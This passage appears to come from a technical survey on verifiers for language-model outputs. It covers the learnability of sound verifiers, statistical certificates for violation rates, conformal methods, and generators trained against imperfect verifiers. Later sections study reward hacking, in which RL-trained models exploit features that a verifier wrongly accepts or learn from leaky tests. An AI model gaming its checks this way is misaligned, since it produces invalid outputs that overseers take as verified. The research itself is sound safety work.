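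*What is Learnable in Valiant's Theory of the Learnable?* (Hanneke, Velegkas and colleagues, 2026) traces this one-sided goal to Leslie Valiant's 1984 paper, which is usually credited with introducing PAC learning. Valiant's learner saw only positive examples and had to avoid false accepts, but it could also ask whether any item of its choice was acceptable. Earlier researchers had shown that without such questions, learning is possible exactly when H still has a low enough VC dimension after all intersections of its members are added.

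Hanneke and colleagues prove that more classes become learnable when the learner can ask whether chosen outputs are allowed. Linear classifiers, which accept everything on one side of a flat boundary, are one such class. But asking doesn't help if the rule allows everything except at most one unknown item and there are infinitely many items. A developer who can ask an expert about chosen outputs may therefore need fewer examples, but only if the requirement has some structure the developer can exploit by asking.

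### Learning from mistakes as they happen

*Online Learnability of Chain-of-Thought Verifiers* (2026) drops the assumption that solutions come from a fixed distribution and lets an adversary choose them. In each round, the learner judges a solution, and an expert then reveals its first faulty step, if it has one. The aim is to limit the learner's total mistakes. H must still contain a perfect verifier.

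If the learner is allowed both to accept faulty solutions and to reject correct ones, it can follow the majority of the verifiers that have been right so far. Every mistake eliminates at least half of those verifiers, so a learner that starts with 2^20 candidate verifiers makes at most 20 mistakes. If the learner must never accept a faulty solution, it can accept only when all the remaining verifiers do. A false rejection might eliminate only one verifier, so the learner can make up to |H|−1 mistakes, where H is the set of candidate verifiers, and the class with one faulty solution can force it to make that many.

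Allowing even one false accept greatly reduces this number. For any class of 2^20 verifiers, the paper's bounds give the following limits.

| False accepts allowed | Maximum mistakes of both kinds |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,048,575 |
| 1 | 1,447 |
| 2 | 184 |
| 3 | 71 |
| 19 or more | 20 |

A learner can beat these limits for some classes. If only one solution is faulty, the learner can accept everything until that solution appears. Accepting it is a mistake, but the expert's correction identifies it, so the learner never makes another. The paper also works out the best strategy when the two kinds of mistake carry different penalties. When only one solution is faulty, the learner minimizes the worst-case penalty by risking the false accept, unless a false accept is penalized over a million times as heavily as a false rejection.

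For the 20 axioms, there is no trade-off between false accepts and false rejections. The learner that requires unanimity makes no false accepts and at most 20 false rejections, because it learns at least one new valid axiom from each false rejection.

### Improving a weak generator

The same paper uses these verifiers to make a weak generator more reliable. It assumes that on most problems, whenever the steps so far are correct, the generator's next step is correct with probability at least α. A correct step must also leave the solution possible to complete, since valid steps could otherwise lead to a dead end. If α = 0.2 and a solution has ten steps, the generator's chance of solving the problem unaided may be as low as 0.2^10, about one in ten million.

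With a verifier, the system can do rejection sampling on whole steps, as tokenwise rejection sampling does on tokens. With a perfect verifier and α = 0.2, it would need at most five tries per step on average, or 50 for the whole solution. If 27 tries at one step all fail, the system answers "I don't know", which would happen on less than 5% of problems.

During training, an expert labels the steps that the generator proposes and corrects the verifier when it makes a mistake. The developer then tests the successive versions of the verifier on new problems and keeps one with low error rates. Let M_s and M_c be the online algorithm's limits on false accepts and false rejections. With high probability over the training process, the final system gives a wrong solution to at most a share

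ε · M_s / (M_s + M_c)

of new problems. This bound includes the effects of retrying, because the verifier learned from a generator that was responding to its verdicts. If M_s = 0, the system never gives a wrong solution.

The number of training problems grows with the number of possible mistakes. For ε = 0.01 and no false accepts, the first stage of training uses about 16,000 problems for the 20 axioms, but about 840 million for the class with one faulty solution.

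Training a verifier on recordings of the generator working with an expert can fail, because the expert never rejects a correct step and so the recordings don't show what the generator does after a wrongful rejection. The paper constructs a generator that often follows a wrongful rejection with a particular faulty step, which never appears in the recordings. A verifier trained on the recordings must either reject many correct steps it hasn't seen or risk accepting this faulty one. Collecting labels while the actual verifier is in use avoids the problem.

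### Do the assumptions hold?

The soundness proof requires the class H to contain a perfect verifier, which is hard to believe if H consists of language-model judges. Kohli's nine judges were sometimes wrong even when they all agreed. A larger class is more likely to contain a perfect verifier, but learning a verifier from it takes more data.

Balcan and colleagues show that, without this assumption, a learner can still find a verifier whose error rate is within ε of the lowest in H, but the number of examples then grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε. For a million candidates, their proof requires about 350,000 examples instead of 1,700. Even the best verifier in H may accept violations.

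Wrong labels can also make the verifier unsound. If a solution labeled correct uses an invalid axiom, the algorithm discards the perfect verifier and allows that axiom from then on. Among 3,400 reference solutions, an error rate of 1% would mean 34 faulty ones. The developer could protect against isolated errors by allowing an axiom only after several solutions have used it. The verifier would then be only probably sound.

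The assumption that problems come from a fixed distribution matters less for the combined verifier than for the one trained on complete lists of reference solutions. The combined verifier is sound wherever problems come from, so unfamiliar ones only make it reject more correct solutions. The other verifier may accept faulty solutions on 1% of problems, and users who choose their own problems can search for those.

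### Other properties of text

In these proofs, a verifier is any rule that accepts or rejects a sequence, so the proofs also apply to requirements such as "the reply gives no phone number". A developer who wants a sound verifier can't list every acceptable reply to a customer and will usually have only a sample. How much data they need then depends on whether the requirement has a helpful structure.

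One such structure is a conjunction, a rule that several conditions must all hold. *Refined Error Bounds for Several Learning Algorithms* (2015) gives conjunctions as an example of an intersection-closed class. Suppose a developer lists 20 conditions that might matter, such as "contains no digits" or "names no other customer". The learner enforces every condition that all the acceptable examples met. At first it will reject some replies for irrelevant reasons, but it never accepts a violation if the true requirement is a conjunction of conditions on the list. If the requirement includes a condition missing from the list, the verifier can accept violations no matter how many examples it is trained on.

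A verifier for factual accuracy can be impossible to learn without labeled violations. Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, study a detector that reads true statements one after another and must eventually decide whether a language model ever produces a false one. The detector knows a list of possible worlds, each with its own set of true statements, but not which world is real. For most such lists, no detector can succeed from true statements alone, however many it reads. If it also receives false statements labeled as false, a detector can succeed for every countable list. This result concerns what a detector can eventually learn, so it doesn't establish how many labels a developer would need.

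For some requirements, even unlimited data would not be enough. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under cryptographic assumptions, no efficient filter can distinguish certain harmful outputs from harmless ones.

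## How can a violation rate be certified, and when does the certificate fail?

A developer who can't prove that a verifier is sound can still test the system on a sample of real outputs. A certificate here is a statement such as "the violation rate is at most 1%", made by a procedure that has probability at most δ of producing a false statement. This probability is over the random choice of sample, and δ = 0.05 corresponds to 95% confidence.

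### Samples without violations

Suppose a developer picks n delivered outputs at random, labels them and finds no violations. If the true violation rate were above α, a clean sample would have a probability below (1−α)^n. The developer can rule out such rates once this probability is at most δ, which requires

n ≥ ln δ / ln(1−α).

At 95% confidence, certifying a violation rate v ≤ 1% takes 299 labeled outputs with no violations, and certifying v ≤ 0.1% takes 2,995. Certifying v ≤ α takes roughly 3/α labels, however many outputs the system delivers.

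A system passes reliably only if its violation rate v is far below the target. A sample of 299 outputs has only a 22% chance of containing no violations if v is 0.5%, and a 74% chance if v is 0.1%.

### Samples with some violations

The Clopper–Pearson bound extends this reasoning to samples that contain violations. If e of n outputs are violations, the upper limit on v is the rate p at which a sample of n would contain e or fewer violations with probability exactly δ:

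Σ C(n,i) · p^i · (1−p)^(n−i) = δ, with i running from 0 to e,

where C(n,i) is the number of ways to choose i outputs from n. With e = 0, this reduces to the earlier formula. The table shows how many labels it takes to certify v ≤ 1% at 95% confidence.

| Violations in the sample | Labels needed | Violations as a share of the sample |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 0% |
| 1 | 473 | 0.21% |
| 2 | 628 | 0.32% |
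| 3 | 773 | 0.39% |
| 5 | 1,049 | 0.48% |

The developer has to choose the sample size in advance. Suppose the developer labels 299 outputs, finds one violation, and then labels another 174 in the hope of passing with 473. Under this plan, a system with v of exactly 1% passes 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

### Testing the verifier or testing the deliveries

In the earlier example, q = 0.0023, t = 1 and the target is v ≤ 1%, so f can be at most about 2.3 in 100,000. To certify that bound on f, a developer needs about 129,000 violating texts and a verifier that rejects every one. Certifying v directly requires labeling only 299 outputs that the deployed loop has accepted, and the developer doesn't need to know q or t.

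The two tests take about the same amount of generation, but the second needs far fewer labels. In the second, the system has to draw about 130,000 texts to deliver 299, and nearly all of the others are violations that the verifier rejects. Nobody has to label the rejected texts, because the user never receives them.

A bound on f is still useful for a system that caps its attempts at N, because the share of requests that end in a violation is at most N·f. The bound is useful only if the violating texts in the test resemble those the generator writes.

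The 299 outputs must be sampled from those users receive, including outputs produced by retries. Sampling only accepted first attempts would underestimate v, because answers delivered after retries are more often answers to hard prompts. Each output should also come from a separate request, because ten answers to one prompt reveal little about other prompts.

All these figures assume correct labels. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) describes a test that combines a few human labels with many from a language-model judge. The test uses the human labels to estimate the judge's error rates, then sets its cutoff to allow for both the judge's errors and the uncertainty in those estimates.

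This helps less when the target is strict. Suppose a judge flags 90% of violations and 2% of acceptable outputs. It then flags 2.0% of all outputs if v is zero and 2.9% if v is 1%. Even after people have labeled 1,000 acceptable outputs, the judge's 2% rate is uncertain by about 0.9 points either way, which is as large as the difference the test has to detect. Having people label 299 deliveries would take less work and be more informative.

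### Choosing a threshold with a guarantee

Developers often want to use the same labels to choose the verifier's threshold. If they test 20 thresholds at 95% confidence and pick one that passes, the chance of a false certificate can be far above 5%. The simplest fix, the Bonferroni correction, divides δ by the number of thresholds. With 20 thresholds, certifying v ≤ 1% then takes 597 clean outputs above the chosen threshold instead of 299.

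*Learn then Test* (2021) provides a more general method. For each threshold, the developer tests the hypothesis that the violation rate exceeds α. If e of the n accepted calibration outputs are violations, the p-value is the probability that a binomial sample of n with violation rate α contains e or fewer violations. The developer then applies a multiple-testing rule that keeps the chance of any false certificate below δ.

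One such rule is fixed-sequence testing. The developer fixes the order of the thresholds in advance, tests each at the full δ instead of dividing δ among them, and stops at the first failure. An unsafe threshold can be certified only if the first unsafe one in the sequence passes its test, which happens with probability at most δ. If no threshold passes, the system abstains on everything.

Conformal risk control instead chooses a threshold to guarantee that the average loss on a new request is at most α. For a system that can abstain, the loss is usually 1 for a wrong answer and 0 otherwise. The guarantee therefore limits wrong answers as a share of all requests, which can be much lower than v, their share of the answers given. For example, a system that answers one request in ten, always wrongly, has an average loss of 10% but a violation rate of 100%.

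Conformal risk control bounds an average loss that is also taken over possible calibration samples, so a system with a 10% guarantee may have a loss of 7% after one calibration and 13% after another. *Learn then Test* instead limits the probability that calibration yields a threshold whose loss exceeds the target.

Both kinds of guarantee are distribution-free. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) explains that they hold however good the model is and whatever the distribution of the data. They would hold even if the scores were random numbers. But calibration examples and future requests must come from the same distribution, or at least be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. The calibration sample can't show that next month's requests will meet this condition.

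A useless score doesn't invalidate the guarantee, but it makes the system abstain more. Even a perfect score can't avoid some abstention. Suppose a system makes one attempt per request and answers a share p of requests with v ≤ α. It then answers at least (1−α)p of all requests correctly. The generator produces correct outputs for only a share q of requests, so p is at most q/(1−α). *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) states the same limit in terms of the base error rate μ = 1−q: the system must abstain on at least (μ−α)/(1−α) of requests. With a generator that is right 70% of the time and a 5% target, the system must abstain on at least 26% of requests.

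### What small calibration sets can certify

In many applications, experts have to label every example, so a developer may have only a hundred or so. Balaji (2026), in *Certified by Abstention*, tested what such samples can certify. Seven open models with 0.8 to 8 billion parameters wrote about 37,000 step-by-step solutions, or traces, mostly to problems from GSM8K. Five signals scored them:

- the probabilities the model gave to its own tokens;
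- two sets of features from methods that translate the model's internal states into words;
- the geometry of the written steps, after another model had turned them into vectors;
- a linear probe, which is a simple classifier trained directly on the internal states.

The calibration sets had 67 to 158 problems, with one trace per problem. The main procedure tested up to 20 thresholds with the Clopper–Pearson bound and the Bonferroni correction, using δ = 0.10. For G thresholds, it can certify an error rate of α only if at least

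ln(G/δ) / (−ln(1−α))

accepted calibration traces are all correct. Balaji calls this the certification floor. It is 51 traces for α = 10% and 104 for α = 5%, more than four of the seven models had in total. If errors make up half the target rate among accepted traces, certifying 10% takes about 195.

Qwen3-8B shows why good models can be hard to certify. It was wrong on about 9% of problems, so its 74 calibration traces contained about seven errors. Certifying even this base error rate would have required a signal that scored 58 correct traces above the threshold and all seven errors below it. The signals were too weak to do this reliably.

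Balaji then set the target at three-quarters of each model's base error rate and drew many calibration samples for each of 21 combinations of model and signal. In 15 combinations, the procedure issued a certificate for at most 10% of the samples. The system accepted 5% of test traces on average, and almost none when the target was fixed at 5%. The probe did best. When the target was the base error rate, it accepted roughly two to three times as many traces as signals that people can interpret.

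A fixed-sequence version of *Learn then Test* raised average acceptance from 5% to 16% and the share of samples that led to a certificate from 10% to 28%. It chose thresholds from training data and began testing at one lenient enough for the number of accepted traces to exceed the floor.

Balaji's simulations suggest that improving the signal helps more than adding labels. For a model with a 16% base error rate, about 500 calibration problems were enough to accept half the traces when the signal's area under the ROC curve was 0.76. When the area was 0.66, 3,000 problems were not enough.

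*Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (Shen, 2026) found similar limits. Eleven small models answered multiple-choice questions from two benchmarks and stated their confidence. With 200 calibration questions per benchmark, the procedure certified an error rate of at most 20% for three of the 22 pairs of model and benchmark, and certified 10% for none. One of the three had an error rate of 8.1% on the test questions, so it probably met the 10% limit, but the calibration sample was too small to certify it.

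### Why a rarely issued certificate can usually be wrong

A valid procedure issues a false certificate for at most a share δ of all calibration samples, counting those for which it issues none. If it issues a certificate with probability P, the chance that an issued certificate is false can be as high as δ/P. When P is no larger than δ, every certificate it issues could be false.

Balaji simulated scores with known error rates to see how often this happens. In one setting, with 78 calibration problems and a target of half the base error rate, the procedure issued a certificate for only 0.4% of samples. The true error rate exceeded the target in 69% of those cases, so false certificates occurred in about 0.3% of all samples, well below the permitted 10%. In an easier setting, the procedure issued a certificate for 56% of samples, and 0.3% of those certificates were false.

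This is a selection effect. When a certificate requires an unusually clean sample, most samples that earn one do so by luck. In the setting with a 69% failure rate, the errors were modest. Half of the false certificates covered systems whose error rate exceeded the target by no more than 11% in relative terms, such as 12.2% instead of 11%. A developer should still calculate P before collecting labels, and treat a certificate with caution if passing was unlikely.

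### New tasks and selected outputs

Balaji also applied thresholds calibrated on GSM8K to other benchmarks, including science questions and logic puzzles, with each model's GSM8K error rate as the target. Across 72 combinations of model, benchmark and signal, the error rate among accepted traces exceeded the target in 40 of the 45 cases where the new benchmark was harder, by up to 28 percentage points, and in none of the 27 where it was easier. The median error rate among accepted traces was 94% of the unfiltered rate, so the signals had lost most of their ability to screen out errors.

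Shen took thresholds set on grade-school science questions and applied them to TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. All five models tested exceeded the 20% error budget, by 1.3 to 30.6 percentage points.

Best-of-N selection can break a certificate even when the task stays the same. For two models, Balaji calibrated the threshold on ordinary traces and then applied it to the highest-scoring of up to 32 traces per problem. With the probe, the error rate among accepted traces rose from 0.87 to 1.52 times the target on Qwen3-4B but stayed at about 0.7 times the target on Qwen3.5-4B. With token probabilities, it rose to 1.12 times the target on one model and 1.25 times on the other.

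A developer who looked only at the measured failure rate across all calibration samples would miss the problem. That rate never exceeded 5.6%, because most samples led to no certificate and therefore no accepted traces.

Calibrating on traces chosen by the same best-of-N rule restores the guarantee. But in three of the four main cases, the system then accepted at most 0.5% of the selected traces. In the fourth, the probe on Qwen3.5-4B, acceptance rose from 9% to 22% because selection had made the outputs more accurate.

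### A certificate inherits its labels

*Certified Against Which Oracle?* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) tested certificates for models that turn questions into database queries. The models wrote 50 queries per question, and the system answered only if enough of them returned the same result. During calibration, a program labeled a query correct if its result matched that of a reference query on one database. The certificate limited wrong answers to 10% of questions.

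Two database experts then judged the answers of two of the models without seeing the program's labels. They judged that one model answered 20.0% of questions wrongly and the other 17.2%. The program had accepted some wrong answers because two different queries can return the same table on one database by coincidence.

Checking each query on several databases didn't solve the problem. The experts judged 15–18% of the answers that this stricter check accepted to be wrong, but only about 37% of those it rejected. Some questions were ambiguous, and some of the reference queries appeared faulty. More calibration examples would have made the estimate of agreement with the program more precise, but would not have changed the share of wrong answers.

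### Guarantees for sets, claims and whole responses

*Conformal Language Modeling* (Quach, Fisch and colleagues, 2023) adapted these methods to open-ended text. Its system samples responses one at a time, discards those that score too low or are too similar to earlier ones, and stops when its confidence in the remaining set is high enough. It uses *Learn then Test* to choose the thresholds for similarity, score and confidence. With probability at least 1−δ over the calibration sample, at least a fraction 1−ε of new prompts will then receive a set containing an acceptable response.

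This guarantees coverage, but the user still has to find the acceptable response. If 30% of responses are acceptable and samples are independent, nine samples contain at least one acceptable response 96% of the time, but on average about six of the nine are unacceptable. Quach and colleagues' method can also highlight sentences so that, with a chosen probability, all the highlighted ones are correct, but this guarantee doesn't cover the rest of the response.

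Whether an output is "acceptable" again depends on an automatic test. For news summaries, a summary's wording had to overlap enough with one written by a person. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) points out that guarantees based on such criteria can still allow incomplete or misleading answers.

A single threshold for all prompts can also hide failures on hard ones. If a system's sets miss on 1% of easy prompts and 40% of hard ones, and a tenth of prompts are hard, the average miss rate is 4.9%, which satisfies a 5% guarantee. *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (Ye, Pan and Li, 2026) makes the threshold depend on features of the prompt, such as its difficulty. In the paper's simulations, miss rates then stayed close to the target at every level of difficulty. The guarantee still applies to sets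 rather than single outputs, and it covers only groups of prompts that the chosen features can describe, since no method can guarantee coverage for every individual prompt without further assumptions.

Other methods return one response. Claim filtering deletes the statements that score below a calibrated threshold. Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling*, instead sample complete responses whose overall score is above a threshold. Their target is essentially the gold distribution g with an adjustable verifier, plus a fixed chance of abstaining. They give abstention a weight β before applying the threshold. If a share s of the model's responses pass, the system abstains with probability

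β / (β + (1−β)s).

With β = 0.1, as in their experiments, this is 18% when half of the responses pass and 92% when 1% do.

Both methods kept the average share of responses with a false claim below the target, counting abstentions as error-free. On mathematics problems, claim filtering left many solutions incomplete once the target for error-free responses reached 60%, because later steps depended on deleted ones. The solutions returned by Emmenegger and colleagues' method were more complete, but it abstained more on hard problems. On biographies, a language-model judge preferred the filtered texts overall because it rated abstentions low.

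For guaranteed generation, the error rate among responses the user receives matters most. On biographies, excluding abstentions, the new method's responses were slightly less likely to be entirely factual than filtered responses. The method's guarantee allows this because it covers the average error rate with abstentions included, and abstentions lower that average.

### Certifying a judge on its own training data

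The tests above need labels that the developer has not used for training. In *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026) certify a safety judge with the same examples that trained it. They extend the counting argument behind the ln|H| formula. If a developer can use L bits to describe how training changed a judge, the judge is one of at most 2^L candidates, and the bound on its error rate grows with L/n.

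Storing the changes made by ordinary fine-tuning takes too many bits for the certificate to be useful. On BeaverTails, a dataset with about 300,000 labeled responses, even a widely used compact method took at least 800,000 bits, and the certificate allowed an error rate of 100%. Lamb and colleagues' most compact version adjusts as little as one number per layer and can store the whole change in about 80 bits. Its certified error rates were 17–23%, but the judges' error rates were up to seven percentage points higher than with ordinary fine-tuning.

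Reusing the training data makes sense when labels are scarce, but these bounds are too loose for a strict violation target. With an 80-bit change and 792 examples, the formula gives a bound above 8% even if the judge makes no mistakes on them. A separate test on 792 examples with no mistakes would give a bound of 0.4%. The formula also combines false accepts and false rejections, so it doesn't determine f or v.

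### Bounding the model instead of sampling it

Some certificates can be computed without sampling outputs. *BEAVER* (Suresh, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) calculates bounds on the probability that a model's response to one prompt satisfies a formal constraint. The constraint must be one that, once broken, stays broken however the text continues. The program reads the model's next-token probabilities, discards prefixes that break the constraint, and expands the most probable of those that remain. The lower bound is the total probability of the finished responses that satisfy the constraint. The upper bound adds the probability of the remaining unfinished prefixes.

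In the example with American cities, the model begins with "New" or "San" equally often. Expanding "San" gives two acceptable cities, so the probability of passing lies between 50% and 100%. Expanding "New" shows that New York fails and New Delhi passes, which brings both bounds to 51%. The calculation is exact, with no sampling error, but only 50% of the model's outputs meet the requirement because New Delhi is not in the United States.

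The program therefore bounds the acceptance rate s for one prompt. A developer can use this bound to estimate how many draws rejection sampling will need, but not to bound v, because s includes accepted violations.

The bounds can be tight after little computation. On 100 algebraic word problems, a solver checked each finished answer against a reference formula. With at most 100 model calls per problem, the average lower and upper bounds for Qwen3-4B were 34.3% and 35.6%. Adding up the probabilities of randomly sampled answers gave looser bounds of 34.1% and 43.3%.

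Suresh and colleagues also tested 204 prompts for Rust code, with instructions designed to elicit insecure code and a limit of 32 tokens. The constraint was that a pattern detector found no known insecure pattern. For 68 of the prompts, the program proved that Qwen3-4B would fail the constraint more than 10% of the time, compared with 9 for the sampling method. If the detector rarely gives false alarms, this is good evidence that the model often writes insecure code on those prompts. A high lower bound on the probability of satisfying the constraint would be weaker evidence of security, because the detector may lack patterns for some flaws. The program also has to start again for every new prompt.

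### What to measure again

Lamb and colleagues state that their certificates apply only while the generator weights, decoding procedure, system prompt and distribution of user prompts stay the same. A certificate based on 299 deliveries also requires the verifier and retry rule to stay the same.

| Change | Why the old certificate may fail | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| New generator, decoding settings or system prompt | q, t and f can all change | Label a new random sample of deliveries |
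| New verifier or threshold | It may accept texts that the old one rejected and nobody labeled | Label deliveries from the new system |
| Different retry cap, or a switch to best-of-N | The mix of prompts or the selection of outputs changes | Sample deliveries under the new rule |
| New users or tasks | Hard prompts may become more common | Sample current traffic, with separate samples for important groups |
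| Revised policy | The requirement r has changed | Relabel old outputs, then test new ones |

Some of these changes happen without a decision by the developer, so a deployed system also needs continuous checks. Labeling ten random deliveries a day gives about 300 labels a month, enough to certify a violation rate of 1% if none of them is a violation. If the rate suddenly rises to 5%, the first violation appears after 20 labels on average, or two days. At 2%, it takes five days on average. The developer has to report every monthly result, because a system whose violation rate is always just above 1% has almost an even chance of passing at least one of twelve monthly tests.

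Random checks work poorly against an attacker who has found a prompt that defeats the verifier. If that prompt accounts for one request in 100,000, an audit of ten deliveries a day would take decades to include a response to it, even if every such response is a violation. Developers have to search for such prompts directly, but a search that finds none does not bound v, and neither does a test with planted violations.

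## What happens when the generator is trained against the verifier?

Training a generator against a verifier makes the generator more likely to produce outputs that the verifier accepts. If the verifier wrongly accepts some violations, training can make those more likely too, by an amount that depends on how the developer uses the verdicts.

Kim and colleagues show that fine-tuning on accepted samples and distribution matching, the method GUARD uses, both minimize KL(g||a′), so both have the gold distribution g as their target. Reinforcement learning instead gives each output a reward of 1 if the verifier accepts it and 0 otherwise, and adjusts the model to raise its average reward, which is its acceptance rate.

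### Matching the gold distribution

Let v(g) be the violation rate of the gold distribution and v(g′) the rate after the developer trains a proposal and filters its outputs. These rates can't differ by more than the total variation distance between g and g′, which by Pinsker's inequality is at most the square root of half the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Therefore

v(g′) ≤ v(g) + √(KL(g||g′)/2).

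By Theorem 2 of the GUARD paper, KL(g||g′) is never larger than KL(g||a′), the quantity that training reduces. Training therefore can't add many violations if it makes KL(g||a′) small enough, but the divergence has to be very small, since even a value of 0.02 allows the violation rate to rise by up to ten percentage points.

A sharper limit follows from the fact that two distributions can't diverge more when we record only whether each text is a violation:

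v(g)·ln(v(g)/v(g′)) + (1−v(g))·ln((1−v(g))/(1−v(g′))) ≤ KL(g||g′).

The table gives the highest possible v(g′) when v(g) = 1%.

| KL(g‖g′) | Limit from Pinsker's inequality | Sharper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0002 | 2% | 1.2% |
| 0.02 | 11% | 4.4% |
| 0.633 (GUARD's keyword experiment) | 57% | 50% |

The keyword verifier accepted no violations. With a verifier that can make mistakes, however, a divergence of 0.633 would rule out very little, and labeling a few hundred delivered outputs would be far more informative.

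Distribution matching still has a useful safeguard, because its g(y)/a′(y) weights stop favoring any kind of accepted violation once it becomes too common in the proposal.

### Why maximizing acceptance has no anchor

Reinforcement learning gives every output the verifier accepts the same reward, no matter how often the model produces it. If the verifier wrongly accepts one invalid output, a model that always writes that output earns the maximum reward, the same as a model that writes only valid outputs.

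*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) analyzes an idealized version of GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. It treats a model's outputs for one prompt as a few recurring types of solution. When several types earn the same reward, training favors whichever was most common at the start until it replaces the others.

They derive this for correct solutions, but the algorithm depends only on rewards, so the result also applies to accepted violations. Suppose a base model uses each of two valid methods 1% of the time and makes one kind of accepted violation 1.5% of the time. The verifier rejects everything else. Under g, 43% of outputs are violations. In the idealized model, maximizing acceptance raises this to 100%, because the violation is the most common accepted type. If the violation had started at 0.5%, training would have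 eliminated it. Training can therefore raise or lower the violation rate, and we can't tell which has happened from the verifier's verdicts.

A penalty for moving away from the base model can tie the generator to it again. The GUARD slides show that penalized training would ideally keep the relative probabilities of accepted texts unchanged, so filtering the trained model's outputs would give exactly g. But real training may not reach that ideal, and many researchers omit the penalty, as Rad and colleagues did in their experiments.

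### Errors that do not depend on the output

Suppose a verifier's errors are random, so that every valid output passes with probability t and every invalid output with probability f. GRPO samples a group of outputs for each prompt. It subtracts the group's average reward from each output's reward and divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, σ. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training raises or lowers the probability of that output.

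In a large group, the average reward is s = qt + (1−q)f. The average advantages are therefore

- valid outputs: (t−s)/σ = (1−q)(t−f)/σ;
- violations: (f−s)/σ = −q(t−f)/σ.

The gap between them is (t−f)/σ. If t is larger than f, training favors valid outputs, and random errors only weaken the signal. If the two rates are equal, there is no signal, and if f is larger, training favors violations. Rad and colleagues' model predicts that, without a penalty, training with any positive t−f eventually reaches the same accuracy as training with a perfect verifier, as long as the generator sometimes produces a valid output.

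They tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python problems with artificial errors. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of the validation problems. The last column shows what the same verifier would do as a filter.

| t | f | t−f | Problems solved after training | Factor by which a filter cuts the odds of a violation (t/f) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% | no violations pass |
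| 90% | 20% | 0.7 | 18.6% | 4.5 |
| 30% | 0% | 0.3 | 16.0% | no violations pass |
| 100% | 70% | 0.3 | 14.6% | 1.4 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% | 1 |
| 50% | 60% | −0.1 | 0.2% | 0.8 |

The two verifiers with t−f = 0.3 gave fairly similar training results, although one is sound and the other is almost useless as a filter. So although Youden's index (t−f) is a poor guide for choosing a filter, it is more informative about training when errors are random. The runs ended after 1,410 steps, so it is unknown whether those with noisy verifiers would have caught up.

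Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, found even greater tolerance of reward errors in mathematics. They reversed the reward for every answer to a randomly chosen share of the questions. With 40% of questions reversed, t−f is only 0.2, yet Qwen2.5-7B rose from about 5% to a peak of 72.02% on MATH-500, compared with 75.85% without errors. At 50%, where t−f is zero, training failed. But Llama-3.1-8B fell to 0% on MATH-500 with only 30% of questions reversed, where t−f is 0.4. Rad and colleagues' formula doesn't predict Llama's failure, which the researchers attribute to its weaker reasoning.

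The Qwen result also doesn't show that the verifier was adequate, because Qwen models can improve on MATH-500 without an adequate verifier. When Lv and colleagues rewarded common reasoning phrases and ignored the answers, the same model still peaked at 70.21%, though its accuracy later declined. *Spurious Rewards* reports gains of 15 to 20 points or more on MATH-500 when a related model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, received random or incorrect rewards. According to Gupta and Joshi, those gains mostly didn't carry over to Llama and OLMo models. They also cite evidence that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had already seen the benchmark. Given the first 60% of each problem, it could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B.

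### Errors the generator can learn to trigger

Real verifiers often make mistakes on outputs with a particular feature, such as a format or a phrase. Suppose a verifier accepts every valid output and also any output with a certain feature, and 5% of violations have that feature when training starts. Then t−f is 0.95, so the formula for random errors predicts almost normal learning.

Suppose a verifier gives a reward of 1 to every output with a certain feature, valid or not, and gives other outputs 1 if they are valid and 0 if they aren't. If 20% of the outputs without the feature are valid, their average reward is 0.2, so training favors outputs with the feature. Once every output has it, the verifier accepts them all, including the invalid ones. All rewards are then equal, and the model can learn nothing more from this verifier. Its final accuracy depends on how often outputs with the feature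 are valid.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested this with sums of several decimal numbers, for which a program can always determine the right answer. They trained OLMo3-7B and Qwen3-1.7B, which started at about 20% accuracy and reached about 90% with a perfect verifier. Then they added errors to the verifier:

- Random errors, and false rejections tied to a format, mostly delayed learning.
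- When the verifier accepted answers that were close to correct, f rose to nearly 100% within about 50 steps and accuracy stopped improving.
- When it accepted any output containing a chosen word, the result depended on the word. Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies of 64.3% for one word and 0.6% for another, compared with 85.6% for a perfect verifier.

The word that caused the collapse belonged to a style of answer in which the model did the arithmetic badly. To measure how each feature was related to correctness, Egashira and colleagues calculated the average advantage that a perfect verifier would give to outputs with that feature. Common features tended to cause collapse if this average was negative and plateaus if it was positive. Rare features usually faded away if the average was negative, but could spread along with correct reasoning if it was positive.

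A lower initial error rate didn't guarantee a better result. When the verifier accepted near-misses on only one side of the right answer instead of both, f fell and t stayed the same. Yet training went worse, especially for OLMo, presumably because the verifier now rewarded systematic overestimates or underestimates.

False rejections were less harmful, but they could still change the answers users would get. When the verifier rejected every answer in English, Qwen learned to answer correctly in Chinese.

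These errors were planted, but language-model judges have similar weaknesses. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, 5 of 10 training runs against a judge collapsed on mathematics problems. In another, the generator exploited a judge that wrote out its reasoning during training, but not a classifier.

### Leaky tests that did little damage

Not every repeated false accept is easy to exploit. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B on the same 250 MBPP tasks in every run. Half of the runs used the original tests, about three per task, and the other half used about 105 automatically generated tests per task. All runs had the same amount of training and no penalty for moving away from the base model.

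After 400 steps, the runs with the original tests had earned 8.37 percentage points more training reward. On held-out tasks, scored with the larger test sets, they were 0.20 points behind, with a 95% upper confidence limit of 0.75 points. The extra reward therefore came from easier tests rather than greater ability.

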